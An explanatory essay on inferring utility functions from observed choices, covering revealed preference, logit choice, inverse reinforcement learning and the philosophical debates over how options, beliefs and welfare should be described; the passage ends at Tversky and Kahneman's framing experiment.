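# How to infer a utility function from observed choices, and what must be assumed

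## What is inferred, and from what

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Nobody can observe such a function directly, so economists, psychologists and computer scientists estimate it from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe two uses of these estimates in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the world's highest rates, which have varied too little for past records to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and used them to calculate how the market would respond to tax rates the country had never tried. At Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved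 route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

An observer infers a utility function from a record of who did what, but that record is not enough by itself. A driver who stays off the motorway may dislike it, believe it is jammed, not know it is there, or have missed the turning. The observer has to assume which of these explains the behaviour.

### Preference, utility and belief

A preference is a comparison in which an agent prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* lists two properties that most theories assume. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options, and transitive if an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. When preferences over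 a finite set of options have both properties, one can always assign numbers to the options so that preferred options get higher numbers.

Those numbers only rank the options. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as scores of 100, 2 and −50, so the differences between scores don't show how much better one option is than another. Economists call this ordinal utility. It is enough for many purposes, but not when the agent has to choose under uncertainty.

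Suppose someone gives an apple utility 1, a ripe banana utility 2 and an overripe banana utility −1, and cannot tell through the peel whether the banana on offer is ripe or overripe. Their choice then also depends on their belief, meaning the probability they give to each possibility. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. If the person thinks the banana is equally likely to be ripe or overripe, its expected utility is 0.5, so they choose the apple. If they think nine bananas in ten are ripe, it is 1.7, so they choose the banana, even though their utilities for the outcomes have not changed.

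If the ripe banana's utility is raised from 2 to 10, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the banana's expected utility at even odds becomes 4.5 and the choice flips. Doubling all the original numbers and adding 3 to each changes no choices. So expected utility needs numbers whose differences are meaningful, as they are for degrees Celsius. This is called cardinal utility (strictly, utility on an interval scale). Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to get it from choices between gambles. With the worst outcome set at 0 and the best at 1, one looks for the gamble between them that the agent finds exactly as good as the middle outcome. The person above would be indifferent between the apple and a two-thirds chance of a ripe banana (with an overripe one otherwise), so the apple's utility on that scale is 2/3.

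A choice rule, also called a planner, a behavioural model or a human model, is a function from utilities and beliefs to choices. "Always take the option with the highest expected utility" is a choice rule, and so is "take the first option that is good enough". To infer utilities from choices, the observer has to assume a choice rule and work backwards from the choices.

When an agent takes a sequence of actions, and each one changes what it can do next, a reward function gives its utility at each step, depending on the state it is in and the action it takes. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Its policy is the probability that it takes each action in each state. Observers see actions sampled from the policy and try to infer the reward function.

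### Two proposals to start from behaviour

Until about 1900 most economists took utility to be an amount of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately, and his successors used only rankings. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed going further by starting from the choices themselves, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and defining preference in terms of choice. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. Choices can sometimes show this. If a household could still afford last year's basket of goods at the new prices but buys a different basket, it has chosen the new one over the old one, and Samuelson would count it as no worse off. "Revealed preference" now refers both to a method, which infers preferences from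 choices, and to a doctrine, which holds that preferences are nothing over and above choices. The method is widely used, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most economists never adopted the doctrine.

Sixty years later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the same problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Russell asked how to do the reverse and find the reward function from the behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, since such models are hard to specify by hand. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and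 Russell then developed three algorithms, and faced the difficulty that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour.

Russell later applied the idea more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He argues that people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly, that a machine should therefore start out uncertain about them, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about what people prefer. Value learning is any method by which an AI system estimates what people want, from their behaviour or their judgements, in order to act on it.

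### From choices to a ranking

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the standard test of whether an agent's choices from a finite set of options fit a ranking. The test uses the one option that the agent picks from each possible menu, where a menu is any non-empty selection from the options. If the agent picks an option from a large menu, the agent must also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols, with c(B) for the choice from menu B, if c(B) ∈ A ⊆ B, then c(A) = c(B). Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Choices meet it if and only if some ranking exists such that the agent always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu.

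Three drinks are enough to see how it works.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| coffee, tea, water | coffee |
| coffee, tea | coffee |
| coffee, water | coffee |
| tea, water | tea |

Coffee is chosen from the full menu, so it ranks first. Tea is chosen when coffee is removed, so it ranks second, and water ranks last. The condition already determines the two middle rows, because if coffee is chosen from the full menu, it must still be chosen when either tea or water is removed. Any numbers that decrease from coffee to tea to water can serve as a utility function.

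The same procedure proves the theorem for any finite number of options. The agent picks from the full set, that option is removed, and the process repeats until every option is ranked. On any menu, the highest-ranked option x was picked while all the others on that menu were still available. The agent therefore picked x from a set containing the whole menu, so by the condition it also picks x from the menu itself. Conversely, an agent that always picks the highest-ranked option satisfies the condition, because the best option in a large set is still the best in any part of the set that contains it.

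The condition rules out a good deal. An agent could fill in the table for three drinks in 24 different ways, and only six of them, one for each possible ranking, pass. With four options it is 24 out of 20,736. An observer who really does see choices from all the menus, and finds that they pass, has learned something. (Most observers see only a few menus, which makes passing much easier.)

An agent who takes coffee from {coffee, tea, water} but tea from {coffee, tea} chooses inconsistently. Rubinstein and Salant point out that what such an agent ends up with depends on how the drinks are offered. The agent takes coffee when offered all three at once, but tea when offered water first and then, after declining it, a choice between the other two.

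An observer may still be able to infer preferences from choices that fail the condition, because the failure may only mean that the observer assumed the wrong choice rule. Suppose a traveller first rules out any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then chooses their favourite from the rest. Hotel B beats hotel C on both counts. When A, B and C are available, the traveller rules out C and chooses A over B. When only A and C are available, C is not ruled out, and the traveller chooses it over A. No single ranking of the hotels fits both choices. But an observer who assumes the two-stage rule can recover both how the traveller rules hotels out and how they compare the rest from choices alone.

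### What standard practice takes for granted

A ranking that fits the choices is still some way from what the agent wants. Rubinstein and Salant find three assumptions in the standard economic approach:

1. The agent identifies the options as the observer does.
2. The agent's choices fit some ranking.
3. That ranking is the agent's real one, the one in the agent's mind.

The theorem concerns only whether the choices fit some ranking. The examples show that the other two assumptions can fail even when the choices fit one perfectly.

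In one example, a decision maker receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, stacked in alphabetical order, and takes A without looking inside either file, because they prefer the top of the pile to the bottom. The observer wrongly concludes that they prefer candidate A. If the files are always stacked alphabetically, this person's choices will pass the consistency test on every menu, and the observer will infer a ranking of candidates that reflects only alphabetical order. Shuffling the files would expose the error, but only if the observer thought to record their order.

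Shuffling does not help with their other example, which they admit is extreme. In it, scientists can measure a person's happiness directly, and the person always chooses the option that gives the least of it, perhaps because of a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb. These choices also fit a ranking, but it is the person's real ranking upside down. Someone who only wants to predict the person's next choice can do so perfectly with the upside-down ranking. But it would badly mislead anyone who wants to say what would make the person better off, or to build a machine that helps.

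Even where all three assumptions hold, an agent's choices only show how it ranks things it can choose between. Suppose two friends have to meet at one of two cafés and cannot call each other. Both would rather meet at the first café than at the second, but would rather meet at either than miss each other. Each friend's choices can show a preference for going where the other goes, but not for meeting at the first café rather than the second, because neither friend decides where the other will be.

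### One hundred lunches

Suppose a person can take either an apple or a banana with lunch, and over 100 lunches takes the apple 70 times and the banana 30 times. The rule "always pick the higher-ranked one" doesn't fit, because the person chose differently from the same menu. Treating the person as indifferent would ignore the fact that they took the apple more than twice as often as the banana.

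The usual remedy is a choice rule that gives probabilities. In logit choice, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

$$P(\text{apple}) = \frac{e^{u_A/\sigma}}{e^{u_A/\sigma} + e^{u_B/\sigma}}$$

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the apple and the banana, and σ is the noise scale. The probability that the person takes the fruit with higher utility approaches 1 as σ shrinks towards zero, and 1/2 as σ grows. Machine learning papers call this rule softmax, Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational choice.

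We can estimate the apple's utility, u, by setting σ to 1 and the banana's utility to 0. The observed share of apples is 0.7, so 0.7 = e^u / (e^u + 1). Rearranging gives e^u = 70/30, so u = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85.

Both settings are conventions. Utilities of 5.85 and 5 would give the same probabilities as 0.85 and 0, because only the difference matters, which is why *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes fixing the reward of one reference action as a standard step. The noise scale serves as the unit of measurement, so 0.85 means that the apple's utility exceeds the banana's by 0.85 times the noise scale. If σ were 2, the apple's utility would come out at 1.69, and the predictions for this person would be the same.

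The standard explanation of the noise in economics, which goes back to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, is that each option's utility has a part the observer cannot see, such as today's appetite or a bruise on the apple. The person takes whichever fruit is better that day, and the choice only looks random from outside. If the hidden parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the type 1 extreme value distribution, the logit formula follows exactly. John Rust extended this in 1987 to sequences of decisions, replacing utility with an action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes after it. Rawat and Rust show that work on inverse reinforcement learning reaches the same formula by adding a bonus to the reward for keeping behaviour varied, though they doubt that people care about variety in their behaviour for its own sake. Researchers who speak of "noisily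 rational" choice often mean that the noise is error. The formula is the same under that interpretation, but it implies that the person chose a banana by mistake on those 30 days, whereas McFadden's explanation implies that they wanted one.

Chance alone leaves some doubt about the figure. If the lunches are independent of each other, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.28. A thousand lunches would narrow that range. They would do nothing about the assumptions that someone makes who reports 0.85 as a measure of how much more this person wants the apple:

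- On perception: the person saw the choice as apple against banana, rather than as the nearer fruit against the farther one, and noticed both fruits every day.
- On belief: the person knew what each fruit would be like. Someone who prefers a ripe banana to any apple, but expects this kitchen's bananas to be overripe, could produce the same 70 and 30.
- On reflection: the person would stand by these choices after thinking them over. Some of the apples may have been mere habit.
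- On the choice rule: the person leans towards the fruit with the higher utility, by exactly the amount in the logit formula, with the same utilities and the same noise at every lunch. A person who leans just as noisily towards the fruit with the lower utility would also take about 70 apples, and the right figure would then be −0.85.

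## Decide what the utility function should describe

Suppose the figure from the hundred lunches is sound, and the apple's utility exceeds the banana's by 0.85. What this difference should measure depends on who will use it. A canteen manager wants to know how many apples to order next month. A psychologist wants to know why this person keeps choosing apples. The person's sister, who will soon start packing their lunch, wants to know which fruit would be better for them.

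The manager needs a utility function that summarises a pattern of choices and extends it to new choices. The psychologist needs one that describes a mental state that helps cause the choices. The sister needs one that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the person. All three may be able to use the same numbers, but each use requires assumptions that the others don't.

| What the utility function describes | The observer must assume | The observer can do without |
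|---|---|---|
| A pattern of choices, used to predict more choices | Later choices will follow the recorded pattern, and the description of the options includes whatever would change a choice | Any claim about the agent's mind or well-being |
| A mental state that helps cause choices | What the agent believed, and how beliefs and preferences together produce a choice | Any claim that the agent gains from getting what it prefers |
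| What is good for the agent | Which choices reflect the agent's good, and that the ranking stays the same when someone else does the choosing | An agent that never errs, if the observer understands its errors |

A utility function can predict someone's choices and still be a very poor measure of their welfare, as with the person in the previous section who always chooses the least happiness. The preferences that cause a choice can also be unrelated to the chooser's welfare, even in ordinary cases. A voter may want one party to win the Senate while knowing that the result will make no difference to their own life. That preference explains the vote, but it doesn't show what would make the voter better off.

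### Two diners at one pizzeria

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, uses a simple example to argue against the doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that preferences are just choices. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but believes it is closed tonight, so he makes the same choice as Vincent despite having the opposite preference.

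Tony's choice doesn't reveal his belief either. An observer who knew that he preferred Vesuvio could infer that he thought it was closed, and one who knew that he thought it was open could infer that he preferred Bella Napoli. But an observer who knows neither his preference nor his belief can't infer either one from his choice. Guala concludes that any attempt to define both preference and belief by behaviour is circular.

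The philosopher Daniel Hausman had argued along these lines for years. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) called revealed preference unclear and urged economists to abandon it. He thought its defenders had mistaken a fair demand, that economic theories be testable, for a ban on mentioning anything subjective. He thought game theory showed this mistake best, because a player's best move depends on what they expect the other player to do and on how they rank outcomes that only the other player can choose between.

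How much the argument matters depends on what the utility function is for. If Tony believes that Vesuvio closes every Tuesday, his record alone predicts where he will eat next Tuesday, but that prediction fails once he learns that Vesuvio is open. A summary of his choices therefore predicts reliably only while his beliefs stay the same. Even then, it doesn't explain why Tony went where he did, because it gives the same account of both men and is wrong about one of them.

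Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the observer needs to know what the agent believes, but argues that this is only a "limited mentalism" about the options. The agent's beliefs go into the description of the options. Tony chose "Bella Napoli when Vesuvio is closed", and Vincent chose "Bella Napoli when Vesuvio is open". The description must also include any other feature that would change the choice if the agent believed it was present or absent. Preference can then still be defined in terms of choice, and the two men's choices no longer suggest that they have the same preferences.

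This deals with false beliefs, but it means an observer can no longer tell what an agent chose just by watching. Two men can walk through the same door and, on this account, make different choices. Much of the appeal of starting from behaviour was that choices could be observed.

The observer must also decide which of Tony's beliefs to include when describing his choice. Tony believes that Vesuvio is closed and that its awning is green, but only the first belief belongs in the description, presumably because he cares about eating there and doesn't care about awnings. If so, the observer has used knowledge of what Tony wants in order to describe what he chose. I think this objection has less force against an observer who only wants to predict Tony's choices. That observer can repaint the awning and see that Tony's habits stay the same, then put up a notice that Vesuvio is open and see that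 he switches. The observer needs no theory of Tony's motives for this test, but does need some assurance that he read and believed the notice.

The behavioural view, which defines preference in terms of choice, also has trouble with choices that nobody has made yet. Someone may never have had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over flakes, this person has no preference between them. If it means never having chosen flakes when toast was available, they prefer each to the other. Defenders of the view therefore usually appeal to what the agent would choose. But what this person would choose if they believed both were available is a fact about them now, before they make any choice. Critics reply that a belief-dependent disposition to choose is just what they meant by a mental preference.

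### Minds, committees and robots

That reply shows that preferences are more than choices, but not that they are always mental. Salt in a packet has a disposition to dissolve in water, though it has no mind. Guala takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs, and he allows very different mechanisms to underlie them. In one of his examples, Tony was once sick after eating a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since, first because his stomach turned, then because he remembered the illness and decided against it, and finally out of habit. It is still correct to say that he prefers not to eat it.

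Some of these mechanisms have little to do with psychology. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates like this:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

Suppose university rules require a three-member committee to compare candidates two at a time and vote. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown by two to one, and Brown beats Smith by two to one. No ranking fits the committee's choices, although each member has a consistent ranking. A person comparing three cars on comfort, speed and price can produce the same cycle by always taking the car that wins on two of the three. The person is saving mental effort and might do better with more time or a clearer layout, whereas the committee needs a different voting rule. Guala would therefore use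 sociology to study committees, engineering to study robots and psychology to study humans.

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states. They argue mainly against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for what they called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List summarise that position as the view that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories are the same if they imply the same choices.

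Dietrich and List object that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists use pots as evidence for theories about the people who used them, and an observer with only choice records may likewise be estimating a state of mind. They also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices permanently, since people can be asked about their reasons. Their argument for including preferences and beliefs is that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories need, as physicists do with electrons, and that the best theories of choice need both.

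Two explanations can fit the same choices but predict different behavior in other situations, as an example from the economist Amartya Sen shows. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. These choices violate the consistency condition for a ranking of apples. One explanation is that the guest wants the other guests' approval. Another is that the guest follows a rule against taking the biggest apple. Both fit the two choices, but a guest who only wants approval might well take the large apple when alone. Asking the guest could also help distinguish the explanations. Someone who treats them as one theory has no reason to check what the guest does alone.

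Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, doubts that people have in mind the preferences that formal models describe. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No strict ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits both days. The model has to rank more detailed options, such as coffee before a meeting and tea on a free day, and may also have to specify whether she is late or whether this is the last tea bag. Thoma argues that people often form no attitude to anything so detailed, even when they choose for good reasons. She would treat the detailed ranking as a summary of choices, from which an observer can infer simpler attitudes, such as a taste for coffee and a wish to stay calm. Such a summary also covers choices made from habit or impulse, and the choices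 of rats and pigeons.

Her argument works against anyone who takes each number in a utility function to stand for a separate judgement in the agent's head. It does less against the weaker claim that something in the agent produces the whole pattern. Suppose an observer sees her only on days without meetings and gives coffee the higher utility every time. As a summary of the record, that is faultless. As an account of what moves her, it is wrong, because it leaves out a concern that would have changed her choice on a meeting day. (Nor does every model need the full list of circumstances. If she never has meetings at weekends, a model of her weekends can leave them out.)

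Hausman's side also argues that if preferring Vesuvio just is choosing it, then "he went there because he prefers it" names no cause and so explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not give a cause; it can instead bring many facts under one pattern. This fairly describes what a summary of choices offers, but an observer cannot learn from such a summary what would happen if something changed.

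Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and would also choose a ticket with an even chance of coffee over a ticket with an even chance of tea. If someone bumps her arm so that she picks up the tea, she will still want the coffee ticket. If her taste changes, both choices will change. Neither choice causes the other, so they must have a common cause.

The arguments from belief and from causes therefore succeed against a behavioural reading whenever the observer wants to know why an agent chose as it did, or what it would do after learning something new. The canteen manager can still use a behavioural reading, as long as the diners' beliefs and circumstances stay much the same. For a committee or a robot, Guala's dispositions are the safer choice, since they support the same inferences without requiring anything that resembles human thought. Some philosophers would call those dispositions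 mental, but the label changes little in the inference, because the observer still has to find out whether a habit, a voting rule or a piece of code underlies the choices.

### Cake or death

None of this settles what the sister should pack. People's choices often vary with things that seem to matter little to their well-being, and *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* points out that it is then far from obvious which choices, if any, should count. Even when an agent chooses consistently and never makes a mistake, the choices don't necessarily show what is good for the agent.

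Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, begin with someone who chooses blueberries over huckleberries. An observer may predict that she will do so again in similar circumstances. But to conclude that she would be better off if someone gave her blueberries, the observer must also assume that she ranks the berries the same way whether or not she does the choosing. Köszegi and Rabin note that much psychological research suggests this assumption is often false.

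They then push the point as far as it will go. Suppose a person cares about which outcome she gets and also about which outcomes she could have had. Write u(x | M) for her utility from ending up with x when M is the set of outcomes open to her. Her utilities satisfy two inequalities:

$$u(\text{cake} \mid \{\text{cake, death}\}) > u(\text{death} \mid \{\text{cake, death}\})$$

$$u(\text{death} \mid \{\text{death}\}) > u(\text{cake} \mid \{\text{cake}\})$$

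She takes cake whenever she has the choice (the first inequality), but she is better off if someone imposes a painful death on her than if someone imposes cake (the second). Made-up numbers show how she compares with an ordinary person.

| Situation | Ordinary person | Köszegi and Rabin's person |
|---|---|---|
| Gets cake, could have had death | 5 | 5 |
| Gets death, could have had cake | 0 | 0 |
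| Gets cake, had no choice | 5 | 1 |
| Gets death, had no choice | 0 | 10 |

A choice between cake and death compares the top two rows, where the two people are identical. The bottom two rows describe situations in which there is nothing to choose. The order of the top two numbers does not restrict the order of the bottom two, so we could not distinguish the two people by their choices, however many we observed.

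Letting her choose between menus, to see which she would rather face, does not solve this problem. Suppose one menu contains only cake and the other only death. While she is picking a menu, both outcomes are still open to her, so she is in the top half of the table again and picks the menu with cake. Adding more stages makes no difference, because her utility depends on all the final outcomes she could have reached.

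Nobody believes such a person exists, but milder cases with the same structure are easy to imagine. A guest who always asks for the cheaper wine may be happiest when the host pours the expensive one without asking. The host can't discover this by offering the guest a choice, but could watch the guest's face or ask about it some other evening. Anyone who accepts Dietrich and List's case for wider evidence could do the same. They would then have to assume that smiles and answers reflect how well off the guest is, which choices can't establish either. The sister packing lunches is in the host's position, and so is any AI system that uses value learning to decide for people rather than to offer them options.

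Köszegi and Rabin think it is usually reasonable to assume that people choose correctly, because what people choose for themselves is mostly a good guide to what they would like to be given. But they argue that every conclusion about welfare depends on some assumption that no action could test, including conclusions drawn by economists who say they rely on choices alone. Correct choice is only one such assumption, so an observer can instead assume that people make a particular kind of mistake, and infer from their behaviour the goals they were trying to reach.

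## Describe the options as the agent sees them

To infer a utility function, the observer has to describe the options the agent was choosing between, and any choice can be described in many ways. For example, an employer might always take the top file, like Rubinstein and Salant's chooser. Given three pairs of files, each stacked in alphabetical order, the employer takes A over B, A over C and B over C. An observer who describes the files by name would infer that the employer ranks A above B above C, while one who describes them by position would infer that the employer ranks top above bottom. These rankings lead to different predictions only when the files are stacked in another order, such as C on top of A.

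Rubinstein and Salant's remedy is to also use the order of the options, which an observer can usually see on websites, restaurant menus and sales brochures. The observer then treats the agent as choosing from a list instead of a set. They study agents who end up with the same option even if they first choose from separate parts of the list and then choose among the winners. Every such agent has a ranking, plus a habit of taking either the first or the last of any options that tie. The employer fits this pattern, with all the candidates tied and a habit of taking the first, so the utility function should give every candidate the same utility.

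### The last apple

Some of what people care about depends on what else is on offer, which makes it harder to observe than a physical fact such as the position of a file. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's aims, values or norms. In a simpler version of his dinner-guest example, a guest politely takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two.

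These choices fail the consistency condition because the guest takes the apple from the larger menu but leaves it on the smaller one. The guest's behaviour isn't confused, though. The observer has used one description, "taking the apple", for two things that the guest regards differently.

| Basket | Coarse description of the choice | Finer description of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | Nothing over an apple | Nothing over the last apple |
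| Two apples | An apple over nothing | An apple that leaves one for others over nothing |

Under the finer description, both choices fit a single ranking in which taking an apple and leaving one for others is best, taking nothing is second, and taking the last apple is worst. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0, for example, would represent this ranking.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, restore consistency in another way. They keep the coarse options but add a list of the choices that a norm forbids, such as "the apple, when it is the only one". The observer then requires only that the agent's choice be at least as good as everything the norm permits. On this account the guest prefers an apple to nothing but obeys a rule, while on the other account the guest prefers nothing to the last apple. Both accounts fit the same choices, but they have different implications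 for a host deciding whether to put the last apple on the guest's plate.

Sen's other example looks similar but has a different explanation. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance instead offers a choice of tea or cocaine, they stay at home, because they have learned something about the house. Suppose tea in a drug-free house has a utility of 10 for them, staying home 5, and tea in a house with cocaine 0. If they are 90 percent sure at first that the house is drug-free, tea has an expected utility of 9 and they go. Once they hear about the cocaine, the expected utility of tea falls to 0 and they stay home. The utilities of the three outcomes haven't changed, but an observer who records only "tea" and "home" will see a preference reversal.

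### Too coarse or too fine

The observer has to decide how much detail to include when describing the options. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, asks what we can conclude when someone picks an apple over a banana. They may prefer apples, or they may have wanted to leave the banana for a friend or to take whatever was on the left. They may even care about taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative is a banana.

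Economists often assume that people care only about the bundle of goods they end up with. This makes it easy to recognise the same options from one day to the next, but it leads economists to misread anyone who cares about something else. For example, they would conclude that the person who left the banana for a friend prefers apples.

Including everything is no better, because an option with every detail written into it never comes up twice. If the observer of the three drinks writes the menu into each option, so that "coffee when the alternative was tea" is a different thing from "coffee when the alternative was water", all 24 ways of choosing pass the consistency test instead of six, because no option appears on two menus. The test no longer rules anything out, and a choice from one menu no longer predicts a choice from another. The hundred lunches would become a hundred unrelated choices,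 and the 70 apples would tell us nothing about lunch 101. (Bossert and Suzumura's method has the same weakness if the observer may invent norms freely, since a norm that forbids everything except what the agent took will excuse any choice.)

In practice, observers usually describe options by a short list of features. The Google Maps estimates use traffic, distance and hills, so no two trips need be alike as long as these features vary across many trips. This may also be closer to how people choose. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people's preferences come from the properties of the options, not from the options taken whole. But someone still has to choose the features, and a feature missing from the list can't get any weight.

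### Rome, mountaineering or home

John Broome proposed a principled limit on how finely options may be distinguished in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. No ranking of the three options fits these choices.

Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So he is comparing four outcomes, which he ranks from best to worst: home when the alternative is Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home when the alternative is mountaineering. This ranking is consistent. But if Maurice may always split an outcome in two when his choices form a cycle, nobody could ever find him inconsistent. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

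Broome offers two remedies. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under his requirement of indifference, the observer may list them separately, but a rational agent must value them equally unless some difference between them justifies a preference. In Maurice's case, both remedies depend on whether it is reasonable to care about looking like a coward. Mamou takes this to be unreasonable, so the two ways of staying at home are either one outcome or equally good, and Maurice's preferences are circular again.

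Someone else could easily answer yes, since many people care what others think of their courage and are not obviously irrational. From the same three choices, an observer who accepts Maurice's reason would report a utility function over four outcomes, while one who thinks it mere vanity would report that he has no consistent preferences. Both reports depend on the observer's judgement about what is worth caring about, though they were supposed to be measurements.

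Broome was criticising the view, which goes back to David Hume, that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent. Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description that already includes whatever matters to the agent, and leaves open whether it ought to matter. That seems right for predicting what Maurice will do. His fear of looking like a coward will affect his choice of holiday whether or not it is reasonable, so the description should include it.

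This replaces an ethical question with an empirical one, but three choices are not enough to answer it. Mamou imagines a woman, Mauricette, who makes exactly the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing, and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. For her it is Rome that needs splitting in two:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
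|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice | Home, when he could have gone to Rome | Rome | Mountaineering | Home, when he could have gone mountaineering |
| Mauricette | Rome, when she could have gone mountaineering | Mountaineering | Home | Rome, when she could have stayed at home |

The philosopher James Dreier would ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative to home is Rome. Maurice can answer, but he can never face that choice, because when he chooses between home and mountaineering, the alternative to home is mountaineering. Offering all three holidays would be a more practical test. If the same concerns apply, Maurice would find staying at home cowardly and should choose Rome, while Mauricette would be homesick in Rome and should choose mountaineering.

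### Which gamble did the agent choose?

When the agent is unsure what an option would lead to, the observer must also describe what the agent thinks it could lead to. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, decision theorists represent each act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. If someone thinks that the apple in the bowl may be made of wax, taking it gives a real apple in one state and a wax apple in the other.

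Schwarz asks how the observer knows that this is the right function. The observer has to identify the same act in both states and see what it leads to in each. The act can be described as "taking the thing that looks like an apple", which the person can do in either state, but not as "taking an apple", because in the second state there is no apple to take.

| What the observer writes down | If the apple is real | If the apple is wax |
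|---|---|---|
| Taking the thing that looks like an apple | Real apple | Wax apple |
| Taking the banana | Banana | Banana |
| The "apple/banana function" | Real apple | Banana |

The last row is a valid function, but nothing this person can do at the bowl will produce it. Suppose a real apple is worth 10 to them, a banana 6 and a wax apple 0, and they think the apple is equally likely to be real or wax. Taking the apparent apple has an expected utility of 5, so they take the banana. An observer who confuses the first row with the last, believing the person could have swapped a wax apple for a banana, would think they had turned down an option worth 8. Nobody would do that unless they liked bananas better than apples, so the observer would wrongly conclude that this person does.

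A description can also match everything the agent believes and still fail. Schwarz makes this objection to Thoma's proposal to describe options in line with the agent's beliefs. Someone knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which, and picks up the petrol. "Taking water" and "taking petrol" are the options they believe they have, yet it would be absurd to infer that they prefer petrol. Describing the option as "taking the cup on the left" avoids the problem.

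How much someone wants "the cup on the left" depends on what they think is in it, so a utility assigned to that description would change whenever their belief did. The observer needs one description to pick out the act and another for the outcomes the agent cares about.

Sometimes no description of the act picks out something the person is sure they can do. Suppose they think there is a small chance that their arms have just become paralysed, in which case they can't take the thing that looks like an apple. The observer could describe the option as "trying to take it", but Schwarz suspects that there will always be some further state in which the person can't do even that. I doubt this matters much for fruit. If paralysis would leave the person with nothing whichever fruit they reached for, the chance of paralysis shrinks the difference between the two options' expected utilities without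 changing which is higher. It matters more when one act is likelier to fail than another. For example, if a robot's gripper often drops round objects, the robot may reach for the banana just to avoid a failed grip.

### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

Sometimes the agent's description of an option depends on how someone else has worded it. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and a group of 155 in terms of deaths.

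| | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72 percent chose this | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28 percent |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: 22 percent chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78 percent |

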